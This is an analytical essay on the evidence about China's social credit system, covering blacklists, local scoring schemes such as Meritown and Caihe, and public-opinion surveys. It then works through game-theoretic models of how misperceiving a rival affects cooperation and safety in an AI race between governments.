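The list of judgment defaulters accounts for most of the blacklisting in China. Brussee puts its share at about 75 percent nationally, and MERICS found a share of between 70 and 90 percent in 28 cities the central government had chosen as models.

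A serious flaw of the list is that it treats small and large debts alike, whereas a score would distinguish them. MERICS found a case in which a company that hadn't paid a fine of about 600 yuan was on the same blacklist as firms that had defaulted on loans of a billion.

### A factory and its regulators

Companies do get ratings, often several at once, because tax authorities, customs authorities and many local environmental regulators each have their own. MERICS compared Jiangsu province's 2019 environmental rules with Wuhan's 2016 trial rules.

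In Jiangsu, a factory starts with 9 points out of 12, which puts it in the second-highest category. If officials give it a warning, it loses one point for six months. Jiangsu also added three kinds of punishment for poor performers, one of which raises the price they pay for electricity and sewage treatment. In Wuhan, the same factory would start with 100 points out of 100 and would not lose any points for a warning. Each regulator does its own scoring from official records, which can draw on government monitoring platforms, some of which track toxic emissions in real time.

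In this case the low rating ends almost by itself, because the deduction expires after six months. Blacklisting is a separate and much more serious process. Suppose the factory also sells dangerous goods, which the market regulator handles. LexisNexis' *SAMR Issues Administrative Measures for the List of Entities with Serious Unlawful* (2026) describes the rules in force since July 2026. The authority handling the case must first impose a relatively severe penalty, and only then does the authority responsible for credit supervision consider whether to list the factory. A listed company can lose access to public contracts, government land and subsidies, and it must go through credit repair to get off the list early.

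A company can have a good environmental rating, a poor tax rating and no blacklist entry. MERICS found no unified credit score even for companies, which regulators rate most. The evaluation rules from spring 2026 could lead to a unified score for companies, like the one Western writers expected for citizens.

### Companies in the documents, people on the lists

MERICS has produced the best count of what the documents cover. Its researchers built a database of 1,456 documents published by national and provincial authorities between 2003 and 2020, drawn from the collections of the State Council and Credit China, the government's credit website. They counted how often the documents mentioned each of the four groups the system targets. They also used official monthly reports and news articles to estimate what share of three of these groups ended up on a blacklist each year between 2018 and 2020.

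| Group | Share of mentions, 2003–2020 | Share blacklisted each year, 2018–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 73.3% | 1–2% |
| Government entities | 13.3% | under 0.1% |
| Individuals | 10.3% | 0.15–0.3% |
| Social organisations | 3.3% | no figures |

The first column shows only what officials write about, so it doesn't mean that 73 percent of the system's measures, or of its punishments, fall on companies. A document that mentions companies fifty times may contain only one rule about them, and one short rule about individuals may affect millions.

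In a country of 1.4 billion people, the 0.15 to 0.3 percent in the second column is between 2.1 and 4.2 million individuals a year. Even at the top rate of 2 percent for companies, China would need at least 105 million companies to blacklist that many. So the blacklists, which can keep people from buying plane tickets, probably include more individuals than companies, even though the rules are mainly aimed at business.

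MERICS supports Jeremy Daum's reading of the high-level texts, which is that an all-encompassing scoring system was never part of the original plan. The State Council once spoke of exploring a "personal integrity score", but it did not become a national programme. Some cities run voluntary point schemes, which MERICS likens to airline loyalty programmes, much as Rogier Creemers did with Sesame Credit. Legislators who believed that Beijing gave every citizen a score had therefore misperceived the system, although it was true that the state kept files on people's compliance and punished some of them harshly.

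### What the documents cannot show

Published rules don't show how officials behave, and some barely restrict them even on paper. The city of Ningbo, for example, lets its environmental department blacklist any violation that the department "believes" should be on the list. Officials can also threaten to blacklist people for conduct that has little to do with credit. In Inner Mongolia, according to MERICS, they threatened parents who took their children out of schools that had switched to teaching in Mandarin.

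Companies can also be pressured without being formally listed. Trivium China (2020), in a report on corporate social credit for a commission of the US Congress, includes "implicit pressure to submit to unfair penalties" among the dangers for companies. If a company pays an unjust fine to protect its record, the paperwork looks like ordinary law enforcement. Public shaming is also hard to trace in the texts. The critique in 9DASHLINE argues that the wider damage to a blacklisted person's reputation is an intended part of the punishment, yet the draft law did not address it.

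MERICS's database draws on two official collections, so it leaves out any confidential instructions, as well as thousands more documents scattered across the websites of ministries and local governments. Counting published documents therefore wouldn't reveal a secret citizen score if Beijing had one. But a secret score would be odd in a system that relies on publicity to deter people, because it couldn't encourage good behavior if nobody knew about it.

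The most important gap is surveillance, which China conducts mostly through other programmes. MERICS names several, including the police camera networks Skynet and Sharp Eyes and a data platform that the authorities use in Xinjiang. It found that these programmes are more covert than social credit, often go beyond what laws and regulations allow, and show a "huge appetite" for big data and AI. A foreign official who corrects his view of social credit would therefore be mistaken to conclude that Beijing is cautious about using AI on its own population.

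## What field studies and surveys in China found

At least one Chinese city has given every adult a social credit score. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas did fieldwork there between 2019 and 2022, and call it "Meritown" to keep it anonymous. The city has about a million people, and its scheme counts as a national model. Some writers call this research "the Stanford study" because SCCEI, a center at Stanford University, published a summary of it, *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*.

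Liu and Rona-Tas read Meritown's scoring rules and 45 other policy documents, observed three communities and interviewed more than 100 residents and officials. Every adult started with 1,000 points, linked to their national identity number. Under the scheme, 124 rules added points and 265 took them away, and the total put each person in one of eight levels, from AAA to D. People at AAA got perks such as cheaper heating, while people at D faced police monitoring. The office that ran the scheme took data from banks, the traffic police and other agencies. It relied on village and neighbourhood committee staff to report everyday behaviour, such as how people disposed of their rubbish.

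About two-thirds of the punishable acts already broke a law or regulation, and the rest reflected the local government's own ideas about good conduct. Committing any of 71 severe offences immediately dropped a person to a lower level. A quarter of these offences were political, the largest category. Two-thirds of the political offences involved petitioning, or taking a complaint to the government. Chinese law allows petitioning, but local officials often discourage it.

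Jay Stanley's 2015 article about citizen scores was wrong about China as a whole, but parts of it fit Meritown fairly well four years later. Everybody there had a score tied to their identity card, and political conduct could lower it.

Meritown is an extreme case, however. Only 19 of China's roughly 330 cities have a local system of this kind, and Meritown's covers the widest range of behaviour. The local government also watched its own staff more closely than ordinary residents. Government employees could lose points for playing cards at work and had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion, though they also had more ways to gain points. Rural residents did worst, with 28 percent of the penalties and only 6 percent of the rewards applying to them, compared with 12 percent of the penalties and 48 percent of the rewards for urban residents.

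### Other cities, and a village

Larger cities have run much milder schemes. Digital Asia Hub studied two cities, including Xiamen, and found that people's purchases and social media posts did not affect their scores. Residents could raise their scores by paying social insurance on time, giving blood or sorting their waste. Xiamen calculated the scores with a model from FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score.

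Few people took part in these schemes. According to MERICS, about 5 percent of residents in Xiamen had activated an account after three years, compared with 1.5 percent in Wuhu and 15 percent in Hangzhou, and fewer still used their accounts regularly. Some cities also dropped their more intrusive ideas. Weihai decided not to count jaywalking or running red lights, and Suzhou never carried out a plan to use data from gaming platforms to penalise video gamers.

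Researchers disagree about whether residents could opt out of city social credit schemes. *Blacklists and Redlists in the Chinese Social Credit System* (Engelmann, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes participation as mandatory in Suzhou and in Rongcheng, a city in Shandong province that *Hobbling Big Brother* also identifies as an official model. MERICS wrote in the same year that participation in city schemes was fully voluntary. Both may have been right at different times, because cities were changing their rules quickly.

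The choice of city also affects what researchers find. *Governing (through) trustworthiness* (Zhang, 2020) draws on policy documents and accounts from local officials and their business partners. Zhang later told the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice that smaller, lower-ranked cities tended to adopt the more comprehensive and aggressive social credit schemes, partly to improve their "branding". Someone who studies only Shanghai or Hangzhou will therefore probably underestimate how harsh these schemes can get.

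*Beyond Trust and Authoritarian Surveillance* (Szwajnoch, 2025) describes one of the harshest designs, used in Caihe, a village in a township of 3,260 people in Zhejiang province. Officials there grade whole households on 24 indicators, including how people talk about politics, whether they look after the environment and whether they take petitions to higher authorities. Each member starts with 100 points. The household gets a green code if everyone keeps at least 90 points, a yellow code if any member falls below 90, and a red code if any member falls to 75 or less. The code goes up on the front door. Because one person's score can change the whole household's code, relatives have a reason to keep each other in line.

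Local officials reported that Caihe had 6.7 lawsuits per 10,000 people, compared with 20.2 in the surrounding county. They had an incentive to report success, and the low rate could also mean that villagers with good cases were afraid to sue. Szwajnoch considers schemes like Caihe's the closest that social credit comes to the "Orwellian" vision, although she thinks officials designed this one around local problems, mainly disputes and environmental damage. The scheme mostly gives praise and rewards, and by 2021 the county had started extending it to other villages.

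Other schemes ended early. The city of Kunshan planned a "civility score" in 2018 and 2019, but the score had disappeared from its planning documents by 2020. Suzhou, which administers Kunshan, launched a similar score in September 2020 and withdrew it three days later because of online criticism. The central government stopped cities from punishing people for low scores. Zhang dates this to guidance from 2019, and Szwajnoch to a ban in 2021. The NDRC did not ban scoring itself, so cities can still reward people for high scores.

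Szwajnoch analysed more than 400 Chinese documents but did not do research in China, because of the pandemic, the sensitivity of the topic and political tensions. Her study is good evidence of what officials planned and reported, but weaker evidence of how villagers in Caihe experience the code on their door. A score's disappearance from planning documents also doesn't quite prove that officials stopped using it.

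### What the published lists contain

For *Clear Sanctions, Vague Rewards*, Engelmann, Chen and colleagues (2019) at the Technical University of Munich downloaded 194,829 records from Beijing's official social credit website. The site's blacklist had about 1.14 million entries, and 98.2 percent of them concerned companies with debts. That share can't be typical of China as a whole, where the courts have blacklisted millions of individual debtors. The Beijing site seems to have covered few of them.

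Engelmann and colleagues found that the authorities explained punishments much better than rewards. Every blacklist entry they collected included a reason, usually with a reference to the law. The redlist honoured 1,557 taxi drivers as "Taxi Stars" and 603 people as "Five-Star Volunteers", but none of its entries explained how anyone had earned the title. The volunteers' entries listed their hours, and everyone had at least 1,500. The researchers suggest that the difference may be deliberate, because a government that explained exactly how to win rewards might have to give out too many of them. They also offer a more mundane explanation, that officials filled the blacklists with existing legal records, which already included reasons. The dates on the entries support this second explanation, since almost 96 percent of the company debtors they collected had appeared on the site on a single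 day in June 2018.

In 2019 the Munich group still expected China to build a nationwide scoring system. Two years later it had examined the platforms of 30 of China's 31 provincial-level governments (Chongqing's server never responded). It found 273 blacklists and 154 redlists, but no scores. People and companies were either on a list or not. The group also found little evidence that the lists used AI.

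Some redlists went well beyond legal compliance. Tibet had one for "Moral Models & Good Political Ideology", and Tianjin had one called "Tianjin Good Man". The study covered only what governments put on public websites, so it can't rule out city scores that residents check in an app. But it makes a hidden national score less plausible, because the provinces didn't publish their lists in a common format.

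Company scores do exist at provincial level. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *China's Corporate Social Credit System*, analysed the scores that Zhejiang's government had published for firms there. The scores were supposed to measure whether a firm obeyed the law, but firms with political connections scored higher. The difference came from a "social responsibility" category, in which firms gained points for government awards and for supporting causes that the Communist Party favours. A foreign company would therefore be wrong to read the scheme as a neutral compliance check.

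### Fragmentation in practice

Social credit is a case of fragmented governance, in which many agencies and local governments rule with different aims, data and enforcement. Each province had its own web server and page design, so the Munich researchers had to write a separate program to collect data from almost every site. Shanxi had 35 blacklists and Inner Mongolia had one. The list of judgment defaulters was the only blacklist that every province had, and its contents differed from one province to another. Of the 28 provinces that published entries, 14 gave an identification number for the person or company, 12 showed whether the debtor had met the obligation, and six gave a date for removing the entry. Without an identification number, an official in another province may not be able to tell which of several people with the same name is the debtor.

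MERICS found similar problems in the 28 model cities. Officials often worked with Excel sheets or the messaging app WeChat, and some cities published records as news items or images. Many cities reported collecting more than a billion pieces of information, but MERICS estimated that even the model cities produced at most one or two pieces of real credit data per resident. In one case, a foreign company had a serious offence recorded on one official platform but nothing on another that should have shown it.

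Poor technology is only part of the explanation, because agencies also have reasons not to cooperate. Szwajnoch's best example is a planned blacklist of people who, for example, spread rumours online. The NDRC and the central bank were among the bodies that ordered it, but they have no clear authority over the Cyberspace Administration of China, which polices the internet and was supposed to enforce it. Szwajnoch found that the blacklist exists only on paper. She thinks the Cyberspace Administration wants to keep deciding case by case whom to punish and how much to reveal. If so, the blacklist's failure doesn't help people who criticise the government online, because the censors can still punish them in other ways.

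Local officials have their own incentives. Kunshan's civility score counted towards two national programmes, social credit and a "civilised cities" award campaign, so officials could fulfil two assignments with one scheme. Knight (2025), in *Trust is good, control is better*, also attributes the system's uneven shape to competing bureaucratic interests and to relations between central and local government. Liu (2025), in *Metricocracy*, draws on fieldwork inside the social credit bureaucracy to describe the result, a system that was meant to help the state see and control society but instead produced opacity, distortion and disillusionment.

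Despite this fragmentation, Szwajnoch found that local governments follow very specific orders from Beijing, and that they stopped punishing people for low scores when told to. They can also act quickly. When Engelmann and colleagues rechecked the provincial platforms in early 2020, 15 of the 25 they could reach had already added blacklists for coronavirus-related offences, such as breaking quarantine or selling fake health products. Local authorities seem to be good at adapting existing tools to new purposes, even though they are bad at building a shared database.

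### What people in China say about it

Surveys suggest that social credit is very popular in China. Kostka (2019) reported the best-known survey, from early 2018, in *China’s social credit systems and public opinion*. According to her summary for MERICS, *China’s social credit systems are highly popular*, the 2,209 respondents were representative of Chinese internet users aged 14 to 65 in age, gender and region. Eighty percent approved of social credit systems, 19 percent were neutral and 1 percent disapproved. Approval was highest among wealthier, better educated, urban and older people.

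Kostka expected educated city dwellers to worry more about privacy. She thinks they approved of social credit partly because it brought them benefits, such as renting a car without a deposit, and partly because they saw it as a remedy for fraud and unsafe food. In Good Authority's *What do people in China think about ‘social credit’ monitoring?* (2019), she writes that 76 percent of respondents considered the general lack of trust in Chinese society a problem.

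Most of these respondents probably took "social credit" to mean something like a loyalty card, so it is hard to know what they were approving of. More than 80 percent had used a commercial scheme, most often Sesame Credit. Only 7 percent knew they were part of a government pilot, and only 11 percent knew even in places that had one.

Fear may also have affected the answers. Engelmann and colleagues question the validity of such online surveys because internet surveillance is widespread. Kostka acknowledges the problem but doubts that it explains her results, because half of the respondents approved strongly and her in-depth interviews gave the same impression. The strong approval is fairly good evidence, since a nervous critic could have chosen "neutral" or mild approval. The interviews are weaker evidence, because a person who doesn't trust an anonymous questionnaire has little reason to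 trust an interviewer.

Even sincere approval may depend on censorship. Xu, Kostka and Cao tested this in 2019 on 750 students at three elite universities (*Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, 2022). They randomly assigned the students to four groups. One group read about social credit being used to maintain order, such as by punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about it being used for repression, such as by punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both uses, and a fourth read about neither. According to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about the repressive use lowered it by 12 percent. Support fell more among students who got their information only from state media. Reading about public order made no difference, presumably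 because the students had already heard that message.

People would have learned little about repression from state media. Xu, Kostka and Cao also analysed roughly 650 state media reports and found only one sentence about possible political repression.

A 12 percent fall from 7.5 leaves support at about 6.6, so most of it remained. The students may really have liked the system. It's also possible that one short text can't undo years of favourable coverage, or that mentioning repression reminded some students to be careful about what they wrote. The experiment shows that missing information raises support, but not how Chinese people would judge social credit if they could read and argue about it freely for a few years. Elite students also may not react like everyone else.

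*Protecting society from itself* (Steinhardt and Göbel, 2026) analysed more than 1,500 hand-coded items from Chinese social media, where people write without a researcher asking them to. It found that the state had some success in presenting deeper intrusion as protection against a society without norms. Censors shape this material too, but people in China have criticised social credit openly enough to end Suzhou's score within three days. In another survey, by the newspaper China Youth Daily, 84 percent of respondents feared being on a blacklist without knowing it. People can apparently approve of social credit in general and still fear what it might do to them.

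### The risk of over-correcting

Researchers who debunked the myth of a national social credit score also documented punishments that most people in democracies would find alarming. The lack of a national score doesn't mean that social credit is harmless or that nothing in the Western accounts was true.

Some of these punishments affect relatives. Judgment defaulters can't send their children to expensive private schools, and MERICS found that some public schools went beyond the rules and excluded defaulters' children. In Caihe, one person's behaviour lowers the grade of the whole household. The 2015 claim that a friend's posts could lower your score was wrong about Sesame Credit, as far as anyone could show, but some Chinese officials have tried penalising people for someone else's behaviour.

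Local governments have also used social credit against people who complain. Meritown's rules on petitioning have parallels elsewhere, and at least ten local governments have included punishments for petitioners or protesters in their schemes, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. In the city of Anqing, officials blacklisted someone for "causing panic" after they posted a video of an ambulance collecting a person with suspected Covid-19, according to MERICS. Rogier Creemers, whom the blogger plagueonbothhouses quotes in *Does China Have a Social Credit System?*, wrote in 2018 that journalists and Human Rights Watch had found politically active people blacklisted without proper notice or any apparent way to appeal.

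Creemers also mentions that Shenzhen used facial recognition cameras to catch jaywalkers and put repeat offenders on a list. Social credit has therefore involved facial recognition in at least one city, although this seems to have been a local exception.

The separate parts of the social credit system may also become more connected. A State Council document from July 2019 made the NDRC responsible for unifying the regional pilots, and guidelines from 2025 address merging credit information. Szwajnoch counts the formula-based public credit evaluation in Zhejiang, an entire province, among the scores for individuals. She thinks officials could use credit records for many more purposes if agencies shared them properly. Much of the case that social credit is mild depends on the system working badly, and Beijing is trying to fix that.

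### The debunkers' reply

Debunkers can accept all of these cases and still reject the popular picture. Szwajnoch looked for ways social credit could strengthen political control over individuals and concluded that it adds little. State agencies would collect most of the data anyway, and China's government has older and more flexible ways to punish dissidents. She found central plans to punish people who disturb public order by gathering crowds, but no detailed rules implementing them. The authorities had blacklisted several dozen teachers nationwide for violating the Party line, compared with millions of people for ignoring court judgments.

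She also considers whether officials keep the system vague on purpose, so that people censor themselves out of uncertainty. She thinks this is unlikely, because Chinese people know so little about social credit. Kostka's numbers support this view, since people who don't know that a pilot exists can hardly change their behaviour in response to it.

Zhang thinks a national citizen score remains unlikely because neither the public nor the central bank would support it. Szwajnoch expects many local officials to resist standardisation because their own versions are easier to adapt. Since 2019, individual scores have been moving towards fewer punishments.

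The reply is convincing about scale and about what the central government has ordered, but less convincing as reassurance. The absence of such a scheme in more than 300 other cities did not help a petitioner in Meritown who dropped a level. Even where social credit creates no new offence, it makes existing repression harsher for its targets, because several agencies can now punish a person for breaking one unjust rule. Much of the reply also relies on published documents, which are the sources least likely to record the abuses that critics worry about.

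### What remains of the popular picture

The popular picture combines claims that need separate answers.

| Claim | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Every citizen has one national score | False. Researchers found no such score in national documents or on 30 provincial platforms. |
| AI and cameras calculate people's scores | False for nearly all of the system, which relies on official records, spreadsheets and reports from local staff. |
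| People with low scores lose basic rights | Exaggerated. Blacklists impose the serious bans. A few cities attached penalties to scores before Beijing stopped them. |
| Your friends' behaviour lowers your score | False as a national rule. Caihe grades whole households, and some schools have excluded defaulters' children. |
| Criticising the government costs you points | Exaggerated as a national rule, but at least ten local governments had punishments for petitioners or protesters. |
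| The state watches people with cameras and big data | True, but mainly of police and security systems. |

The last claim is the most serious, and Xinjiang is the clearest example. The authorities there use a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which belongs to the security apparatus and is separate from social credit. According to MERICS, cameras covered almost the whole country by 2021, and city police were testing AI and big data analysis with help from large technology companies.

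Szwajnoch cites research by the political scientist Minxin Pei, who found that people still do much of the work in Chinese surveillance. Like social credit, the security systems also have inconsistent standards and data that regions can't easily combine, but the authorities have still used them in Xinjiang. Fragmentation is therefore poor evidence that a Chinese programme is mild.

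## Models of how a wrong belief about a rival changes cooperation

Scholars of conflict have modeled how a false belief about a rival can change what a government does, mostly without AI in mind. Their models don't imply that governments should simply think better of their rivals, because, as Jervis points out, both overestimating and underestimating hostility have led to war.

### Spirals and failed deterrence

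A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares two models Jervis described of how misperception causes war. In both, a government wrongly expects its rival to comply and chooses its policy on that basis.

In the spiral model, a rival only wants security, but a government mistakes it for an aggressor. The government makes threats or builds weapons, the frightened rival does the same, and each side takes the other's response as proof of bad intentions. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor, but the government thinks it only wants security. The government offers concessions, and the rival concludes that it can take more. A summary of Jervis's argument on adambrown.info links the spiral to the First World War and the failure of deterrence to the Second World War, when aggressors underestimated how willing other powers were to fight.

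Many spirals start from a security dilemma, the subject of Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Steps that one state takes for its own safety look threatening to another, which responds in kind. For example, Washington might train an AI system to find weaknesses in its own networks, and Beijing might fear that the system could find weaknesses in Chinese networks just as well. Beijing would be right about that, so the spiral could start without any misperception. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* treats this as one of three kinds of spiral, each with its own causes and solutions.

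Conciliation can stop a spiral but encourages an aggressor, and firmness has the opposite effects. A government therefore needs to know which kind of rival it faces, but it may be wrong about this. The belief that China gives every citizen a score is the kind of error that feeds a spiral, because it makes China look more threatening than the evidence on social credit warrants. Correcting it would help if Beijing wanted a workable AI agreement, but could do harm if Beijing planned to cheat for unrelated reasons and the correction made Washington less careful.

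### Kydd on mistrust and reassurance

The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that two peaceful states can end up in conflict even if both reason correctly. In his models, a state is either a security seeker, which prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival, or an expansionist, which prefers exploitation. Each state knows its own type but can only estimate the other's. A security seeker won't cooperate if it thinks its rival is too likely to be expansionist, or if it trusts its rival but expects the rival not to trust it.

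States can sometimes overcome mistaken distrust through costly signals, which are actions that an expansionist state would lose too much by imitating. For example, cutting the army hurts a state more if it plans to conquer its neighbours. Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) finds that reassurance can work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. In AI, a government might open one data centre to foreign inspectors before asking for anything in return, which would be riskier if it secretly planned to break an agreement, because it would have more to hide.

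Domestic policy can also signal a government's intentions abroad. Between 1985 and 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and made it easier for Soviet Jews to emigrate, and Western governments came to trust him more. If governments do judge rivals this way, a false account of China's social credit system could make them trust its promises about AI less. True accounts of repression could also lower trust, perhaps by more.

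Signals don't always require a large sacrifice. *Costly Concealment* (Yoder and Spaniel, 2022) argues that a state can reassure others just by keeping up a cooperative public line. A signal's effect also depends on its audience. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* found in the laboratory that signals worked in the direction Kydd predicted. But in survey experiments on the Iran nuclear deal, *Price of Peace* (2020) found that signals mostly persuaded the Americans who needed reassurance least.

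### A worked example

In the illustrative game below, two governments each decide whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or race ahead. The payoffs are invented, and the table shows only one government's because the game is symmetric.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Government restrains | 4 | 0 |
| Government races | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both show restraint, but a government that does so alone gets nothing. Each will therefore show restraint only if it expects the other to. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's example of two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone.

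Let *p* be the probability the government assigns to its rival showing restraint. Restraint is then worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, which means *p* ≥ 2/3. A government that thinks its rival is 60 percent likely to show restraint will therefore race, even though it would much prefer that neither side did.

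Acemoglu and Wolitzky derive the general form of this threshold. They set the payoff for mutual peace at 1 and for mutual conflict at 0. A state that attacks a peaceful rival gets *g*, and a state that stays peaceful while its rival attacks loses *l*. Peace is possible only if each side thinks the chance that the other will attack no matter what is at most 1/(1 + *l*/(1 − *g*)). Rescaled to these units, the payoffs in the table give *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, so the highest chance at which peace is still possible is 1/3.

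The result requires trust on both sides. Suppose Washington is certain that Beijing would keep an agreement, but Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Washington is an aggressor. Beijing will race, and Washington, knowing this, will race too. Correcting American misreadings of China would not prevent this race without also correcting Chinese misreadings of America. Even with enough trust on both sides, a race is still possible because each side would race if it expected the other to.

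Detecting cheating early makes restraint less risky. Suppose the government detects a breach in time with probability *d* and can then resume its own work, so that it gets 2 instead of 0. The threshold for *p* falls to (2 − 2*d*)/(3 − 2*d*), which is 0.5 when *d* is 0.5. This calculation ignores the chance that the rival catches the government cheating. If the rival were equally likely to detect a breach, the government would gain less from cheating and the threshold would fall further, to 0.4.

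### What a rival wants and what it can enforce

A rival government may want to keep an agreement but fail to make its companies comply. A model can roughly account for this by treating *p* as the chance that the government wants to restrain its companies, multiplied by the chance that it can do so if it wants to.

Jervis makes a similar distinction between misreading a state's motives and misreading the situation it faces. He observes that when a rival does something unwelcome, leaders usually conclude they misjudged its motives. He suggests investigating whether misjudging the situation is the more common error. For example, if a Chinese company trained a forbidden model because a provincial government had protected it, Washington would probably blame Beijing.

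The popular picture of social credit may get both factors wrong. An American official who believes the citizen score exists might think China can make everyone obey but doesn't much want to limit its own AI. Suppose he puts China's will at 0.4 and its capacity at 1, so his estimate of *p* is 0.40. If the true figures are 0.9 and 0.7, because Beijing is keener on an agreement than he thinks but its agencies enforce rules unevenly, the true *p* is 0.63.

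| Chance of catching a breach | Restraint pays if *p* is at least | Official believes 0.40 | Official believes 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | Races | Races |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | Races | Restrains |
| 0.8 | 0.29 | Restrains | Restrains |

With these numbers, correcting the official's belief changes the outcome only if the chance of catching a breach is between about 15 and 67 percent. Below that range, even an accurate belief isn't favourable enough for him to show restraint. Above it, he shows restraint despite his error, because he doesn't have to rely as much on Beijing. Better information about a rival and better checks on its behaviour can therefore partly substitute for each other, but in this example better information doesn't change the outcome if there are no checks.

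Learning the truth can also make an agreement less likely. A second official already believes that Beijing wants an agreement, but also wrongly believes that it controls every company in China. She puts will at 0.9 and capacity at 1, so *p* is 0.90 and she favours restraint even without any means of catching breaches. After reading the research on fragmented governance, she lowers capacity to 0.7. This brings *p* down to 0.63, just under the threshold of 2/3, and she now favours racing. The myth of total state control makes Beijing look sinister but also able to keep its promises, and debunking it removes both impressions.

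In the basic game, a government loses twice as much by wrongly trusting a rival as by wrongly suspecting one. If the rival is certain to race, a government that restrains gets 0 instead of 2. If the rival is certain to restrain, a government that races gets 3 instead of 4. Even a fairly trusting government therefore has a reason to be careful. When the government has an even chance of catching a breach, either mistake lowers its payoff by 1. A single round probably understates the harm of misplaced suspicion, though, because a rival that restrains and gets nothing for it is unlikely to restrain again.

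### How one false alarm can become permanent

In the worked game, each government decides once and learns nothing afterwards. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also study a version with many rounds, in which the two sides take turns moving first and sometimes mistake a peaceful move for a hostile one, which is their narrower sense of "misperception".

With the payoffs from the worked example, suppose that each side starts out 20 percent suspicious that the other is an incurable aggressor, and that one peaceful move in ten looks hostile. Washington moves peacefully and Beijing misreads it. By the model's formulas, Beijing's suspicion jumps to 71 percent, so it responds with hostility. Washington sees the hostile response but doesn't know that Beijing misread its move, so its own suspicion rises to 57 percent. It rises less than Beijing's because Washington allows for the possibility of an earlier misreading.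 In this setup a side stops making peaceful first moves once its suspicion exceeds about 44 percent, so both sides stay hostile forever even though both wanted peace.

The outcome is much better if both sides can see when a misreading has happened. Washington then understands why Beijing turned hostile and keeps making peaceful moves until Beijing reads one correctly, so two peaceful states are certain to cooperate eventually. A state may therefore benefit from finding out how a rival interpreted its last move, even if neither side learns anything new about the other's system of government.

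None of this helps if the two sides start with suspicion above the 44 percent cutoff. They are then hostile from the first round, and because a peaceful state behaves exactly like an aggressor, neither can learn that it was wrong. A belief in the citizen score would do harm by raising a government's initial suspicion.

Kydd argued that such tragic conflicts between peaceful states are probably "a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this holds in a game played once but may fail in a long relationship. If each side remembers only the other's most recent move, each mistake does more damage when mistakes are rarer, because a hostile-looking move is stronger evidence of bad intentions. Trust takes longer to recover, and the long-run share of time in conflict doesn't fall to zero. Acemoglu and Wolitzky also assume that each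 side cares only about the current round. Governments that valued the future more might take a risk to learn about their rival, which would make permanent conflict less likely.

### When knowing a rival's capabilities makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

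Armstrong and colleagues compared what happens when teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and a μ of 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

- 0 percent if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own;
- 33 percent if each team knows only its own;
- 42 percent if each team knows both.

A team that sees a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' takes big risks only when it is weak, and weak teams seldom win.

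However, knowing a rival's capability sometimes lowers the risk. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 1, the risk is 56 percent when teams know only their own capability and 42 percent when they also know their rival's. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can hinder the trust teams would need to agree to slow down.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to the model. The team with the highest score always wins in the earlier version, but here a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A team with a half-point lead wins about 62 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and more than 99 percent of the time when it is 10.

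In the plotted case, which has high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a state with a half-point lead already wins 95 percent of races. In less decisive races, public knowledge is safer, because a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks. When the loser's tests can also cause a disaster, as they presumably could with AI, both states take fewer precautions, because each gets only part of the benefit from them.

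Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private information with the missile race of the 1950s. Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961, when Washington discovered its mistake, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. They suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. They give one historical case for each of four situations, so the cases illustrate the model but do little to test it.

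The missile example also doesn't quite match their mathematics. Washington held a false belief about Soviet missiles, but the states in the model know the true range their rival's capability comes from and reason correctly about it, even though they don't know the capability itself. The same is true of the teams in *Racing to the Precipice*. Both models deal with uncertainty, so they don't show what a misperception would do.

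### Knowing how a rival governs AI

The race models are about information on capability, meaning how good a rival's AI is, rather than information on governance, such as whether the rival requires safety tests and whether companies obey. So they are not evidence that governments are better off not understanding each other's AI rules.

Under the payoffs that Emery-Xu and colleagues use, a state that learns its rival is more careful than it thought should become more careful itself, and the reverse also holds. A careful rival is slower, so there is less pressure to keep up, and it is less likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Accurate information about governance therefore makes the race safer if the rival's rules are better than their reputation, and more dangerous if they are worse. Some information covers both governance and capability, since an inspector who checks a safety test may also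 learn how capable the model is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues come closest to addressing governance when they consider types of government. They assume that autocracies worry less about disasters than democracies do, partly because research on war found that democracies take more care to reduce casualties. Under this assumption, a democracy takes fewer precautions when competing with an autocracy than with another democracy. If American officials wrongly assumed that China worries less about disasters than the United States does, they could cut corners on safety unnecessarily.

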